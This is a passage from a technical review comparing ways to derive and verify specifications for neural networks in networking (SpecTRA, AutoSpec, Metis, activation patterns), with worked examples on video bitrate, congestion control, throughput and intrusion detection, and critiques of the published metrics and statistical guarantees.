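Chaudhary and colleagues also tested rules from the verifiers' competition. These rules had zero support for the references in both applications, meaning that no recorded decision fell inside any of the boxes. This is expected, because the benchmark's creators chose the boxes to test verifiers rather than to match real traffic.

However, it is unclear which rules Chaudhary and colleagues tested. They cite *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), but the systems problems in that edition appear to cover only database indexes and cardinality estimation. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists six video networks but does not list congestion control, and they took their small and big Pensieve designs from that year's problems. Some of its video rules require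 monotonicity, which compares two inputs, so it isn't obvious how to compute their support from single decisions. The zero is good evidence that competition rules can miss ordinary behaviour altogether, but it does not measure the current set.

### Checking Pensieve and Aurora

Chaudhary and colleagues then gave the rules to the verifier α,β-CROWN, with ten minutes for each.

| Network | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
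|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve, small | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Pensieve, medium | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| Pensieve, big | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Aurora, each of three networks | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The big Pensieve network breaks 28 of the 30 rules, but in the recordings it followed them in 97 or 98 per cent of the decisions they cover. These results are compatible because a single bad input in a box is enough to break a rule, while the recordings show how often such inputs occur. Some of the counterexamples may also describe impossible histories, as with whiRL, because the rules constrain only the buffer and three download times, and the verifier could give every other input any value within its recorded range.

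An attack that follows the network's gradient toward an extreme output also found violations. In one case, the buffer was high and only the last download had been slow, but the big Pensieve network chose the lowest bitrate, while the buffer-based algorithm would have chosen 1850 kbps. In another, the buffer held a single chunk and the previous download had been slow, but the network chose 4300 kbps, while the buffer-based algorithm would have chosen 300 kbps. Any expert would call the second choice a mistake, because it could freeze the video. The first is a matter of judgement, because one slow download may be followed by slower ones.

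For Aurora, the problem is the rule itself, which forbids an output of exactly zero. Aurora's output varies continuously with its inputs, and a box has no gaps, so if the network raises the sending rate at one point in the box and lowers it at another, its output must be zero somewhere on the line between them. Only a network that raises the rate everywhere in the box, or lowers it everywhere, can satisfy the rule, and such a network would be useless as a congestion controller. Outputs of exactly zero hardly ever occur in recordings, which explains the perfect confidence. They may also be hard for a verifier to find, which could explain the timeouts.

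### References that break their own rules

If the reference algorithms define correct behaviour, they should at least satisfy the rules derived from them. The buffer-based algorithm does, but MPC broke the rules in 13 per cent of the decisions to which they applied, CUBIC in about a fifth and BBR in 19 to 25 per cent.

Two of the video rules show how this happens. Both have the same limits on download times: 0.2 to 4.1 seconds for the latest, and 5.4 to 9.2 and 2.8 to 6.6 seconds for the two before it. The first rule covers buffers from 7.8 to 9.2 seconds and allows bitrates of 300, 750 and 1200. The second covers buffers from 8.2 to 8.9 seconds, a range entirely within the first, and allows 300, 750, 1850 and 2850. SpecTRA puts a bitrate in a postcondition only if a reference algorithm chose it in that cluster, so a reference algorithm chose 1850 and 2850 in the range covered by the second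 rule, where the first rule forbids both. That algorithm must have been MPC, because the buffer-based algorithm broke no rules. The box around the first rule's cluster also enclosed cells that did not belong to the cluster.

Together the two rules allow only 300 and 750. Nobody decided that this was right for the smaller box.

In congestion control, the same visible inputs can also lead to different decisions. Ferreira, Ware and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering Congestion Control Algorithm Behavior*, tried to recover the formulas of such algorithms from recorded traffic. They point out that each step depends on the algorithm's internal state as well as on what it observes. After a loss, for example, the older algorithm NewReno halves its previous congestion window, so predicting the new window requires knowing the old one. BBR implementations usually also track their position in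 a repeating cycle of pulses. When SpecTRA pools decisions made in different internal states, "faster", "slower" and "no change" can all end up in the same cell, which it then drops. This may be why SpecTRA found only one rule, and why the references break that rule so often.

### Old faults and better decisions

An algorithm can still have faults after years of use. Ferreira and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the first version of BBR converges to unfair shares of the bandwidth in many scenarios. SpecTRA's single congestion rule is too weak to reproduce this unfairness, but a more detailed set of rules derived from BBR might require a network to be unfair in the same way.

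The video rules do seem to have inherited a fault. The only rule that forbids the lowest bitrate reads

10.9 ≤ b ≤ 12.3 ∧ 4.1 ≤ d₁ ≤ 7.9 ∧ 1.5 ≤ d₂ ≤ 6.6 ∧ 1.5 ≤ d₃ ≤ 5.4 ⇒ R ≠ 300

Chaudhary and colleagues present the rule derived from the buffer-based algorithm as an improvement on the experts' rule, which forbids the lowest bitrate only when downloads take less than four seconds. They argue that a player with more than two chunks in the buffer can choose a higher quality. But suppose the connection delivers 240 kilobits per second, the last three chunks came at the lowest bitrate, 300, and took 5 seconds each, and the buffer holds 11 seconds of video. Another chunk at 300 would arrive in 5 seconds, before the buffer runs out. A chunk at 750, the lowest bitrate that the derived rule permits, would take 12.5 seconds and freeze the picture for 1.5 seconds. The buffer-based algorithm doesn't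 use download speed, and the derived rule doesn't use the bitrate of the last chunks. A network that used either could correctly choose 300 and would count as faulty.

A neural network that improves on its reference algorithm has to depart from it somewhere, even where the reference makes no mistake. Mao and colleagues built Pensieve because, in their view, existing algorithms follow fixed rules based on "simplified or inaccurate models" of the networks they run on. Suppose a player has 10 seconds of video in its buffer and fetched the last three four-second chunks at a bitrate of 1200 kilobits per second, taking one second for each. This implies a connection of 4.8 megabits per second. A chunk at 4300 would arrive in about 3.6 seconds, so the player could sustain that bitrate while the connection lasted. SpecTRA's rules forbid both 2850 and 4300 here. A player that obeyed them would have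 to fetch two chunks at 1850 before its buffer passed the 14.8 seconds required for the top bitrate. The delay lowers Pensieve's own score by 4.9 points, which is more than the penalty for a second of frozen picture. The caution might help if the connection were about to fail, but the designers hoped the neural network would learn to make that kind of prediction.

The choice of references matters too. Ferreira and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which six congestion control algorithms each ran on at least 2 per cent of servers, and report that Google quietly released a revised BBR in 2017. Chaudhary and colleagues do not test how the rules would change with a different pair of references.

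### Guidance, and the work left to a person

Chaudhary and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They describe the rules as "guidance rather than strict requirements" and as likely, not certain, descriptions of trustworthy behaviour. They say networks should copy some of what the references do and avoid the rest, so that they can still outperform them. A developer could also use the rules to choose between two networks that perform equally well, preferring the one that obeys more of them. A workshop version from July 2025, *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Networking Systems* by Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, keeps the premise, but its abstract omits the earlier statement that the rules "show evidence of being correct".

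This is a reasonable defence of rules used for testing, where a violation prompts someone to investigate. It is a poor basis for training a network until it obeys every rule, since that would also teach it the reference algorithms' mistakes. SpecTRA can't tell good behaviours from bad ones, so an expert would have to decide which to copy by reading the 30 rules and working through cases like the ones above.

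The program also needed expert choices before it could start. Chaudhary and colleagues selected the references and reduced Aurora's output to three values. They took the input features from the experts' 2021 rules, so the generated specifications depend on the manual work they are meant to replace. They then tried different history lengths, grid sizes and thresholds, and kept the settings with high support and confidence on the training recordings. Choosing settings this way favours broad rules that are easy to obey.

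Once those choices are made, a developer can easily update the rules by recording the references under new network conditions and rerunning the program, which takes half a minute. Moving to another system is harder because it requires at least one trusted algorithm that makes the same decision from inputs also available to the neural network. Where no such algorithm exists, the rules can be generated from data, as in *AutoSpec* (Jin, Yan and colleagues, 2024).

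## Specifications learned from labelled data, compared with an expert's

AutoSpec, which Jin and colleagues first described in September 2024 and have since revised, learns specifications from labelled data, meaning recorded inputs paired with the answers that turned out to be right. It needs no reference algorithm, and developers usually have the data already because they need it to train the network.

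Jin and colleagues tried AutoSpec on four tasks:

- Toy spiral: tell which of three spirals a point belongs to, from its two coordinates.
- Throughput prediction: predict a mobile base station's next throughput from the last four readings.
- Intrusion detection: label a network flow (a summary of one connection) as harmless or as a type of attack, from 78 features.
- Beam management: work out which of several narrow radio beams a transmitter is using, from 4,096 numbers sampled from its signal.

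### How a decision tree produces boxes

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one input with a threshold. To grow one, a program tries many possible questions on the data, keeps the one that best separates the labels, and repeats this within each of the two resulting groups. When the labels are classes, AutoSpec measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity,

1 − Σ p_c²

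where p_c is the share of the group that has label c. A group with only one label has an impurity of 0.

Suppose there are ten throughput recordings, five followed by a slow reading and five by a fast one. The impurity is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. The question "is the latest reading at most 4?" puts five slow recordings and one fast one in one group, and four fast ones in the other. The impurities are now 0.28 and 0, or 0.17 on average when weighted by group size. Asking whether the reading before that was at most 3 then separates the one fast recording from the five slow ones. Three final groups remain, called leaves, and each gives a rule:

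- latest ≤ 4 and previous ≤ 3 ⇒ slow
- latest ≤ 4 and previous > 3 ⇒ fast
- latest > 4 ⇒ fast

The answers to the questions on the path to a leaf set the limits of its box, and an input that none of those questions tests has no limits. The most common label in the leaf becomes the postcondition.

Every possible input reaches exactly one leaf, so the boxes leave no gaps and can't overlap and contradict each other as SpecTRA's did. But the second rule in the example is based on a single recording and applies to an unlimited region. If throughput has just dropped from 900 to 0, this rule requires the network to predict "fast".

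When the output is a number, the tree's questions are chosen to reduce the squared error, and each leaf allows any output within one standard deviation of the leaf's mean. If the outputs in a leaf follow a normal distribution, about 32 per cent of them fall outside this range, even among the recordings that produced the rule. A leaf with one recording has a standard deviation of zero and allows only one exact value.

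### The grid and clustering baselines

Jin and colleagues compared the tree with two simpler methods. The first, a grid, divides each input's range into ten equal parts, discards cells without data, and derives an output for each remaining cell in the same way as for a leaf. The second, clustering, groups nearby inputs with the standard k-means algorithm and draws the smallest box that contains each group.

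Neither method uses the labels to set its boxes, so a cell or cluster may contain several classes. Both methods can also leave some inputs without a rule. With the grid, this happens in cells that had no data, and with clustering, it happens in the space between boxes.

### Precision, recall and F1 for specifications

AutoSpec scores a set of specifications on recordings that it did not use to generate them. Each recording has an input x and a true answer y, and counts as one of the following:

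- a true positive (TP) if x lies in at least one box and y satisfies every rule that applies
- a false positive (FP) if x lies in at least one box and y breaks a rule that applies
- a false negative (FN) if x lies in no box

In other words, a false positive is a recording for which the rules demand something other than the true answer. The scores are

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

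F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision measures how often the rules are right where they apply. Coverage here is (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN), and recall is the same ratio without the false positives. A set of rules that constrains every input and is right at least once therefore has 100 per cent recall, however often it is wrong. A tree gets this score almost automatically.

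A rule that allows everything would score perfectly, so Jin and colleagues discard loose rules first. A rule about classes must name exactly one class. In the current version, a numerical range may span at most 20 per cent of all observed outputs, up from 10 per cent in 2024.

All 30 of SpecTRA's video rules would fail this test because each allows at least two bitrates. The experts' requirement that Pensieve should eventually avoid the worst resolution, which Jin and colleagues criticise as too loose, would also fail. Their criticism is reasonable when downloads are consistently fast. But two bitrates can be equally good, and a rule that must name only one would then wrongly exclude the other.

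### An expert's rules for throughput

Jin and colleagues asked one human expert to write specifications for a throughput predictor. This appears to be the only published test that compares hand-written and learned rules for such a component on the same labelled data.

The expert's rules divide throughput into levels from 0 to 9 and rely on two principles. If the last four readings rise or fall steadily, the trend should continue, and if they are stable, the next reading should be similar. A program checks every combination of four levels and keeps those that fit a principle. For a trend, it fits a straight line to the four levels and extends it to the next reading. After 0, 1, 2 and 6, the line reaches 7, so the network must predict level 7. After 5, 4, 1 and 0, the line reaches −2, which is below the range, so the network must predict level 0.

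In every published example of a rising or falling trend, no level repeats. If this holds for all the expert's rules, they cover 430 of the 10,000 possible combinations (210 rising, 210 falling and 10 stable). Yet they covered 41 per cent of the test recordings, probably because throughput often stays at one level.

The current version of the paper gives these results for 791,904 test recordings:

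| Method | TP | FP | FN | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 294,505 | 34,121 | 463,278 | 89.6 | 38.9 | 54.2 |
| AutoSpec | 569,134 | 222,587 | 183 | 71.9 | 99.97 | 83.6 |
| Grid | 612,015 | 176,663 | 3,226 | 77.6 | 99.5 | 87.2 |
| Clustering | 550,910 | 240,141 | 853 | 69.6 | 99.9 | 82.1 |

The expert's specifications have a precision of 294,505 / (294,505 + 34,121) = 89.6 per cent and a recall of 294,505 / (294,505 + 463,278) = 38.9 per cent. Their F1 is 589,010 / 1,086,409 = 54.2 per cent. Calculated the same way, AutoSpec's precision is 71.9 per cent, its recall 99.97 per cent and its F1 83.6 per cent.

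AutoSpec's 29-point lead in F1 over the expert comes entirely from coverage. Its rules apply to 463,095 more recordings than the expert's, but they are correct for 274,629 more and wrong for 188,466 more, so about 41 per cent of the added coverage is wrong. F1 counts a wrong rule and a missing rule as equally bad, which makes the added coverage look worthwhile. But a wrong rule is worse than a missing one for a developer who retrains a network until it obeys every rule.

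The simple grid beat AutoSpec, with higher precision and an F1 of 87.2 per cent. Ten bins for each of four inputs give 10,000 cells, few enough to fill from the data. The grid is in effect the expert's table of combinations, with nearly every row that matters filled in by counting. Its success suggests that with four inputs and plenty of recordings, broad coverage requires neither an expert nor a tree.

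The 2024 version reported a very different result for AutoSpec, with a precision of 98.45 per cent and an F1 of 99.22, well ahead of the grid's F1 of 87.86. The grid's score has hardly changed since, so whatever changed between the versions mainly affected the tree. The stricter output limit of 2024 probably doesn't explain the difference, because AutoSpec had a rule for every test recording in that version too.

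The current version also sets aside separate data for tuning. By its description, 60 per cent of each dataset generates the rules and 30 per cent tests them, but the test counts for the toy spiral add up to 540 of its 900 points, or 60 per cent. This may be a mistake in the description. If not, the spiral test did not use fresh data.

Jin and colleagues also used AutoSpec's rules to check a small network trained on the same throughput data. The verifier found one case where throughput had been rising but the network predicted a sharp drop, and another where throughput had been falling but it predicted a rise. These look like real faults, but the expert's rule about trends covers such cases, so they don't show that learned rules find faults an expert would miss.

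### Too many inputs for an expert or a grid

The expert could not write any rules for intrusion detection or beam management because the inputs were too complicated, and their number was only part of the reason. Eliyahu and colleagues wrote boxes with 30 pairs of limits for Aurora, but those inputs were three familiar quantities repeated ten times. The 4,096 numbers from a radio signal have no such meaning individually.

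The grid also failed. With 78 inputs, the grid has 10⁷⁸ cells, and Jin and colleagues stopped their program after six hours on a 64-core processor. The program goes through every cell, including the empty ones. A better program could list only the occupied cells, which can't outnumber the recordings, but most new inputs would probably fall into cells with no rule.

| Task and method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
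|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection, clustering | 88.98 | 98.97 | 93.71 |
| Intrusion detection, AutoSpec | 99.96 | 100 | 99.98 |
| Beam management, clustering | 38.05 | 10.65 | 16.65 |
| Beam management, AutoSpec | 43.22 | 100 | 60.36 |

The current version reports that AutoSpec's F1 is on average 68 per cent higher than the second-best method's. Nearly all of this gain comes from beam management, where AutoSpec's F1 is 3.6 times that of clustering.

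For intrusion detection, AutoSpec's rules were wrong about only 288 of 798,114 flows. Part of this accuracy is easy to achieve because most recorded traffic is harmless. Zaro (2026) prepared a cleaned copy of the same dataset for *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, and 83.5 per cent of its flows are harmless. On that copy, a rule that labels every flow harmless would catch no attacks but would still have a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of 91 per cent, close to what clustering achieved.

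For beam management, AutoSpec's rules specified the wrong beam for 25,550 of 45,000 signals. The data come from *DeepBeam* (Polese, Restuccia and Melodia, 2020). Each beam distorts the radio wave slightly, and DeepBeam's neural network identifies the beam from these distortions wherever they occur in the signal. A box can't do this, because each of its limits applies to one fixed position in the signal. Each path through AutoSpec's tree contains at most 70 tests, so a rule restricts at most 70 of the signal's 4,096 numbers. A pattern that arrives slightly later may fall outside all of those positions.

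Polese and colleagues report accuracies of up to 96, 84 and 77 per cent for sets of 5, 12 and 24 beams. Jin and colleagues do not say which set they used. Even if a network were only 77 per cent accurate on their test signals, it would be right and the rules wrong for at least 34 per cent of them (77 − 43). A verifier would count these correct answers as violations.

A decision tree that predicts labels could replace the network as well as supply rules for it. If the tree is nearly always right, as in intrusion detection, a developer could deploy it instead of the network. Jin and colleagues cite evidence that decision trees can match neural networks on some tasks. When the network is clearly better, however, the tree is a poor guide to what the network should do. The rules are perhaps most useful between these two cases, where they can point a developer to possible errors in the network.

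### The statistical guarantee

The current version of AutoSpec attaches a guarantee to each rule. Each of N recordings gets a mark Z, which is 1 if the recording satisfies the rule and 0 if not. The average mark is α̂, and α is the average that unlimited data of the same kind would give. The guarantee limits how far α can fall below α̂.

If the recordings are independent, Markov's inequality gives, for any t > 0,

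Pr(α̂ − α ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−tNε) × (E[e^(t(Z − α))])ᴺ

Since Z always lies between 0 and 1, the expectation is at most e^(t²/8), a result known as Hoeffding's lemma. The right-hand side is therefore at most e^(−tNε + Nt²/8). This is smallest at t = 4ε, which gives Hoeffding's bound:

Pr(α̂ − α ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2Nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the risk of error one is willing to take, and solving for ε gives

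ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

With N = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin ε is √(2.996 / 100,000) = 0.00547, or 0.547 percentage points. If 99 per cent of the recordings satisfy a rule, then with 95 per cent confidence its true accuracy is at least 98.45 per cent.

Throughput histories don't fit the assumption of independence well, because two neighbouring histories share three of their four readings, so the real margin for them is probably wider. The larger problem is what the average measures. The objections below are this report's analysis, not the paper's findings.

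AutoSpec averages errors over all N recordings, including those outside the box, which cannot break the rule. If a box contains 100 of the 50,000 recordings and the rule is wrong about all 100, its accuracy inside the box, where it applies, is zero. But the other 49,900 recordings still count as successes, so the measured accuracy is 99.8 per cent and the guaranteed accuracy is 99.25 per cent.

A developer needs to know the accuracy inside the box, and only the recordings inside it count towards that estimate. With 100 of them, the margin is √(2.996 / 200) = 0.122, or 12.2 percentage points. A rule that is right about all 100 is therefore guaranteed an accuracy of at least 87.8 per cent, while a leaf with a single recording supports no guarantee.

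To test the guarantees, AutoSpec draws 100 subsets from the test data, each a tenth of its size. A rule passes if it reaches its guaranteed accuracy in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the subsets. All of AutoSpec's rules passed on all four tasks, including beam management, where their precision was 43 per cent.

Both figures can be true because the errors are spread over many boxes. The published results don't give the number of leaves for beam management, but if there were 1,000, the 25,550 errors would average about 26 per leaf, or 0.06 per cent of the 45,000 test signals, and the average rule would score 99.94 per cent. With N = 50,000, a box with fewer than 274 recordings can hardly fail the test, because its errors would fit within the margin even if the rule were wrong every time.

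The pass rate is a poor measure of whether the rules are right. Of the throughput rules produced by clustering, 97 per cent passed, even though the rules required the wrong answer for 30 per cent of the recordings they covered.

### Boxes that come from the same data

Hoeffding's bound assumes that somebody fixed the rule before looking at the N recordings, but a tree is built by searching the data for boxes in which the labels agree. If AutoSpec then measures α̂ on the same data, part of the agreement will be due to chance.

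Suppose a coin toss decides each label and a program examines 10,000 separate boxes with five recordings each. All five labels in a box agree with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16, so about 625 boxes will have rules that fit their recordings perfectly. Those rules will be right half the time on new data.

Data mining researchers met this problem long before anyone applied their methods to neural networks. Webb (2006), in *Discovering Significant Patterns*, showed that standard search methods can find many spurious patterns in random data. Many of the patterns these methods found in real data failed a statistical test on data held back from the search.

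Holding data back is the simpler remedy. A program grows the tree on one part of the data and calculates α̂ on another, so the boxes are fixed before the second part comes into play. The bound then applies to each box, though not to all of them at once. With 1,000 boxes and δ = 0.05, up to 50 guarantees could be false on average. Dividing δ by the number of boxes K corrects for this:

ε = √( ln(K/δ) / (2N) )

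For K = 1,000 and N = 50,000, the margin grows from 0.547 to 1.00 percentage points, which is a small price.

If no data are held back, K must count every box the search could have chosen, not only the ones it kept. Roughly, each input's two limits can come from about N²/2 pairs of recorded values, so n inputs allow (N²/2)ⁿ boxes. With N = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.9 points for four inputs, 12.8 for 78 and 93 for 4,096, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. A tree can't produce all of these boxes, so the true correction is smaller, but it still grows with the number of inputs. Using held-out data avoids it altogether.

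The precision figures in the tables are more trustworthy than the guarantees in this respect, if the figures do come from held-out recordings. They are also calculated only on the inputs to which a rule applies.

### What happened and what should happen

Even with unlimited data, the rules can only be as good as the labels. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the existing approach "data as specification", because each recorded example defines correct behaviour for the inputs near it. They prefer rules based on which neurons are active inside the network. AutoSpec applies the examples much more broadly, to a whole leaf rather than a small neighbourhood.

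In beam management, the correct label is known because whoever recorded the signal knew which beam the transmitter used. In throughput prediction, however, the same four readings can precede different outcomes, so a network may make the best possible forecast and still be wrong.

*Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) explains that researchers commonly use the time of an attack and the addresses of attacker and victim to decide which network flows to label as attacks, which makes mistakes likely. AutoSpec's intrusion data come from CICIDS2017, a 2017 collection. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen reconstructed or relabelled more than 20 per cent of its traffic traces in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* reports further labelling flaws, and notes that practitioners often assume such labels are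 correct and rarely verify them. A tree can learn a systematic mistake and then score well on test data that contain the same mistake. AutoSpec's precision of 99.96 per cent therefore measures agreement with labels that may be wrong.

Detectors trained on labelled data can also miss kinds of attack that are absent from that data. Zaro trained four detectors on a corrected version of the data, two built from many decision trees and two neural networks, and set each to raise false alarms on about 1 per cent of harmless flows. They caught nearly all attacks of the kinds in their training data, even when Zaro tested three of them on later traffic. When Zaro left one family of attacks at a time out of the training data, the tree-based detectors caught on average 76 and 40 per cent of the missing family, and the neural networks 26 and 23 per cent.

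AutoSpec's tree learns from the same kind of labels as these detectors, and it has a rule for every possible flow, including attacks that nobody has recorded. If a new attack reaches a leaf marked harmless, the specification requires the network to classify it as harmless. Complete coverage is harmful in that case, and an expert who wrote no rule for unfamiliar traffic would have produced a better specification.

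Jin and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or biased data can produce incorrect rules, but they argue that experts also learn from observing a system, that expert rules can also be wrong or incomplete, and that one could keep only the learned rules with a high probability of being correct. Filtering by accuracy inside the box, on held-out data, would remove rules that rest on a few recordings or on chance, but it would also lower coverage. On throughput, a fair comparison would keep AutoSpec's most reliable boxes until they cover 41 per cent of recordings, as the expert's rules do, and check whether their precision exceeds 89.6 per cent, but the published totals aren't detailed enough to do this.

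A filter of this kind cannot catch a rule that reproduces a wrong label, because the filter relies on the same labels. The problem is worse for components that make decisions. All four of AutoSpec's tasks are prediction or classification tasks, where the data contain something like a right answer. A video player's log contains the bitrates that the player chose, and a tree trained on it would learn both the good and the bad choices. Someone would first have to judge which choices were good, and Pensieve was hard to specify by hand because that required the same judgement.

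## Rules read out of the trained network itself

The rules can also come from the trained network. This requires no reference algorithm or labels, because a program can run the network on any number of inputs and record its outputs.

### Turning Pensieve into a decision tree

Meng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*, argue that network operators don't need to know how individual neurons behave. They need to know which inputs lead to which decisions. Their program, Metis, therefore converts a controller such as Pensieve into a decision tree, the kind of model that AutoSpec fits to labelled data. Metis fits the tree to the network's own choices:

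1. Run the network in its usual environment, record each state with the decision made there, and grow a tree on the records.
2. Let the tree make the decisions. Its mistakes lead to states that the network would not have reached, so record what the network does from there and grow the tree again. Repeat until the tree follows the network closely.
3. Resample the records so that states where a mistake is costly appear more often, and retrain the tree.
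4. Prune branches that add little accuracy.

For the resampling step, let V(s) be the total reward expected from state s if the network makes every decision, and Q(s, a′) the total if the player first takes action a′. Metis picks a record with a probability proportional to

V(s) − min Q(s, a′), with the minimum taken over all actions a′

Suppose V is 20 when the buffer is almost empty, and the worst choice would reduce the total to −5. When the buffer is comfortable, V is 30 and the worst choice would reduce the total to 28. Each state's weight is the difference between its two figures, so the first state gets 25 and the second gets 2. This weighting step improved viewing quality on 73 per cent of the network traces.

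Pensieve's tree can have up to 1,000 leaves. Pruning it to 200 leaves lowered the score by less than 0.6 per cent, and the conversion takes under 40 seconds. As with AutoSpec, each leaf gives one rule.

The top two layers of the tree split on the last bitrate, an input that existing algorithms did not emphasise. Meng and colleagues connected that input directly to the network's output layer and retrained the network. It then scored 5.1 per cent higher on test data.

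### The two missing bitrates

Pensieve avoids two bitrates, 1200 and 2850 kilobits per second. Other researchers had already reported this, and Meng and colleagues found the same thing when they counted how often Pensieve chose each bitrate. Network conditions might explain why a player never uses the lowest or highest bitrate, but these two are in the middle of the range.

The count was suspicious but did not prove a fault, so they simulated a steady link that could carry about 2850 kilobits per second of video. The best policy on such a link is to choose 2850 every time, and three hand-designed algorithms settled on it. Pensieve chose it for only 0.4 per cent of chunks and otherwise switched between 1850 and 4300. This is clearly worse by Pensieve's own score, because the player can't average more than about 2850 for long. The mixture therefore gets no more points for quality than a steady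 2850, and every switch between 1850 and 4300 subtracts 2.45 points.

The tree copied this behaviour. Meng and colleagues suggest that once the network had found four bitrates that earned good rewards, training kept reinforcing them and the network stopped using the other two.

They then restored the missing bitrates in the tree, without changing the network, by repeating the rare records until the missing bitrates had frequencies of about 1 per cent in the tree's training data. On recordings from a 3G mobile network, the new tree scored about 1 per cent higher than the original network on average, and 4 per cent higher at the 75th percentile. Changing the reward and retraining the network would have taken hours or days, and the network might still not have used the two bitrates.

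A developer can also deploy the tree instead of the network, and then the tree's rules describe the running controller exactly. At 1200 kilobits per second, Pensieve's network adds 9.36 seconds to a web page's loading time, while the tree adds 0.06 seconds.

### Patterns of active neurons

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, derive rules from the network's hidden neurons. A neuron is on if its output is positive and off if its output is zero. A neural activation pattern consists of a set A of neurons that must be on and a set D of neurons that must be off. All other neurons are free. The specification for class c is

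for all x: (every neuron in A is on and every neuron in D is off) ⇒ f(x) = c

The idea is based on the observation that inputs of the same class tend to switch the same neurons on and off in a trained network, even when the inputs look quite different.

To mine a pattern, a program runs all the training examples of one class through the network and counts how often each neuron is on. With a threshold δ of 0.99, for example, a neuron goes into A if it is on for at least 99 per cent of the examples, and into D if it is on for at most 1 per cent. A verifier then looks for an input that follows the pattern but gets a different answer.

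Here is an invented network with four hidden neurons. It chooses between a low and a high bitrate from the throughput t, in megabits per second, and the buffer b, in seconds:

n₁ = max(0, t − 2)

n₂ = max(0, b − 8)

n₃ = max(0, n₁ + n₂ − 1)

n₄ = max(0, 3 − n₁ − n₂)

It chooses the high bitrate if n₃ − n₄ is positive. Take two examples of that choice:

- With t = 5 and b = 12, the four neurons output 3, 4, 6 and 0.
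- With t = 6 and b = 6, they output 4, 0, 3 and 0.

In both examples, n₁ and n₃ are on and n₄ is off, while n₂ differs, so the mined pattern is (on, free, on, off). Whenever n₃ is on and n₄ is off, n₃ − n₄ is positive, so every input that follows this pattern gets the high bitrate. These inputs don't form a box, because a fuller buffer can make up for a slower connection.

### How much the patterns certified

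The usual neighbourhood for an image classifier lets every pixel change by up to ε. Geng and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to compare such neighbourhoods with patterns. The largest ε in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, but any two images of the same digit differ by much more than that in at least one pixel. Neighbourhoods around the training images therefore covered none of the test images. The pattern for the digit 1 covered 959 of 1,135 test images, or 84 per cent, and a verifier proved that the network labels every input that has this pattern as a 1.

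With δ at 1.0, the pattern covered 99 per cent of these test images, but it was too loose to exclude most of the possible wrong labels, even near a single image. With δ at 0.90, it covered only 11 per cent. Coverage falls sharply because δ applies to each neuron separately. If each of several hundred neurons has exceptions in up to 1 per cent of images, many images will be an exception for at least one neuron.

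On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, Geng and colleagues verified an ε ten times larger for three of seven images. This guarantee covers only inputs in the neighbourhood that also follow the pattern, and it rules out only one wrong label. Geng and colleagues don't show how much of the neighbourhood follows the pattern, so the verified region may have grown by much less than the increase in ε suggests.

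None of these datasets came from a computer system. The nearest case is an illustration in Geng and colleagues' later paper on minimal patterns, which uses a network that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. In one slice of its input space, neighbourhoods around three examples covered 4.2 per cent of the region where the network advises a weak left turn. A pattern mined from the same three examples covered 10.6 per cent, and one mined from the whole region covered 26.4 per cent.

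### Removing unnecessary neurons

A mined pattern usually includes neurons that aren't needed for the guarantee. Geng and colleagues remove the condition on one neuron at a time and use the verifier to check whether the guarantee still holds. If it doesn't, they restore the condition.

In the four-neuron network, freeing n₁ is safe because the proof used only n₃ and n₄. Freeing n₃ is also safe, because if n₄ is off, n₁ + n₂ is at least 3, so n₃ is at least 2. But n₄ can't be freed as well, because that would leave no conditions, and an input with t = 0 and b = 0 gets the low bitrate. The minimal pattern is therefore "n₄ is off". It covers inputs that the mined pattern excluded, such as t = 1 and b = 20, where n₁ is off.

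Calling the verifier once per neuron takes a lot of computation, so Geng and colleagues also tried two shortcuts. One frees random groups of neurons together. The other uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool the network, to estimate which neurons matter before calling the verifier. The table gives the results for the digit 0.

| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Verifier calls | Test images covered (%) |
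|---|---|---|---|
| Mined pattern | 751 | 1 | 71.5 |
| One neuron at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8 |
| Random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.0 |
| Adversarial examples | 618 | 15 | 81.3 |

In a smaller test on breast cancer data, freeing one neuron at a time reduced the two patterns from 102 and 93 neurons to 31 and 32, and raised coverage from about 80 to about 95 per cent. The starting figures are somewhat uncertain, because the mined pattern for the digit 1 covers 70 per cent of test images in this paper but 84 per cent in the 2022 paper, for what appears to be the same network.

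Each call could take up to five minutes, so 751 calls could take 63 hours for a single digit. If a call timed out, the neuron stayed in the pattern, so the pattern may contain unnecessary neurons. "Minimal" also means only that no remaining condition can be removed, and starting with a different neuron might produce a shorter pattern.

Geng and colleagues estimate that the minimal pattern for the digit 4 covers a region a billion times larger than the mined pattern's. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and lengthening every side of a box by 2.7 per cent in that many dimensions multiplies its volume by a billion. The share of test images covered is a better measure of what the search adds.

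### What a network does and what it should do

The minimal pattern in the four-neuron network also covers t = 0 and b = 11, where the network selects the high bitrate even though the connection is delivering nothing. This is a bad decision, but a verifier would correctly prove that the network always selects the high bitrate under this pattern.

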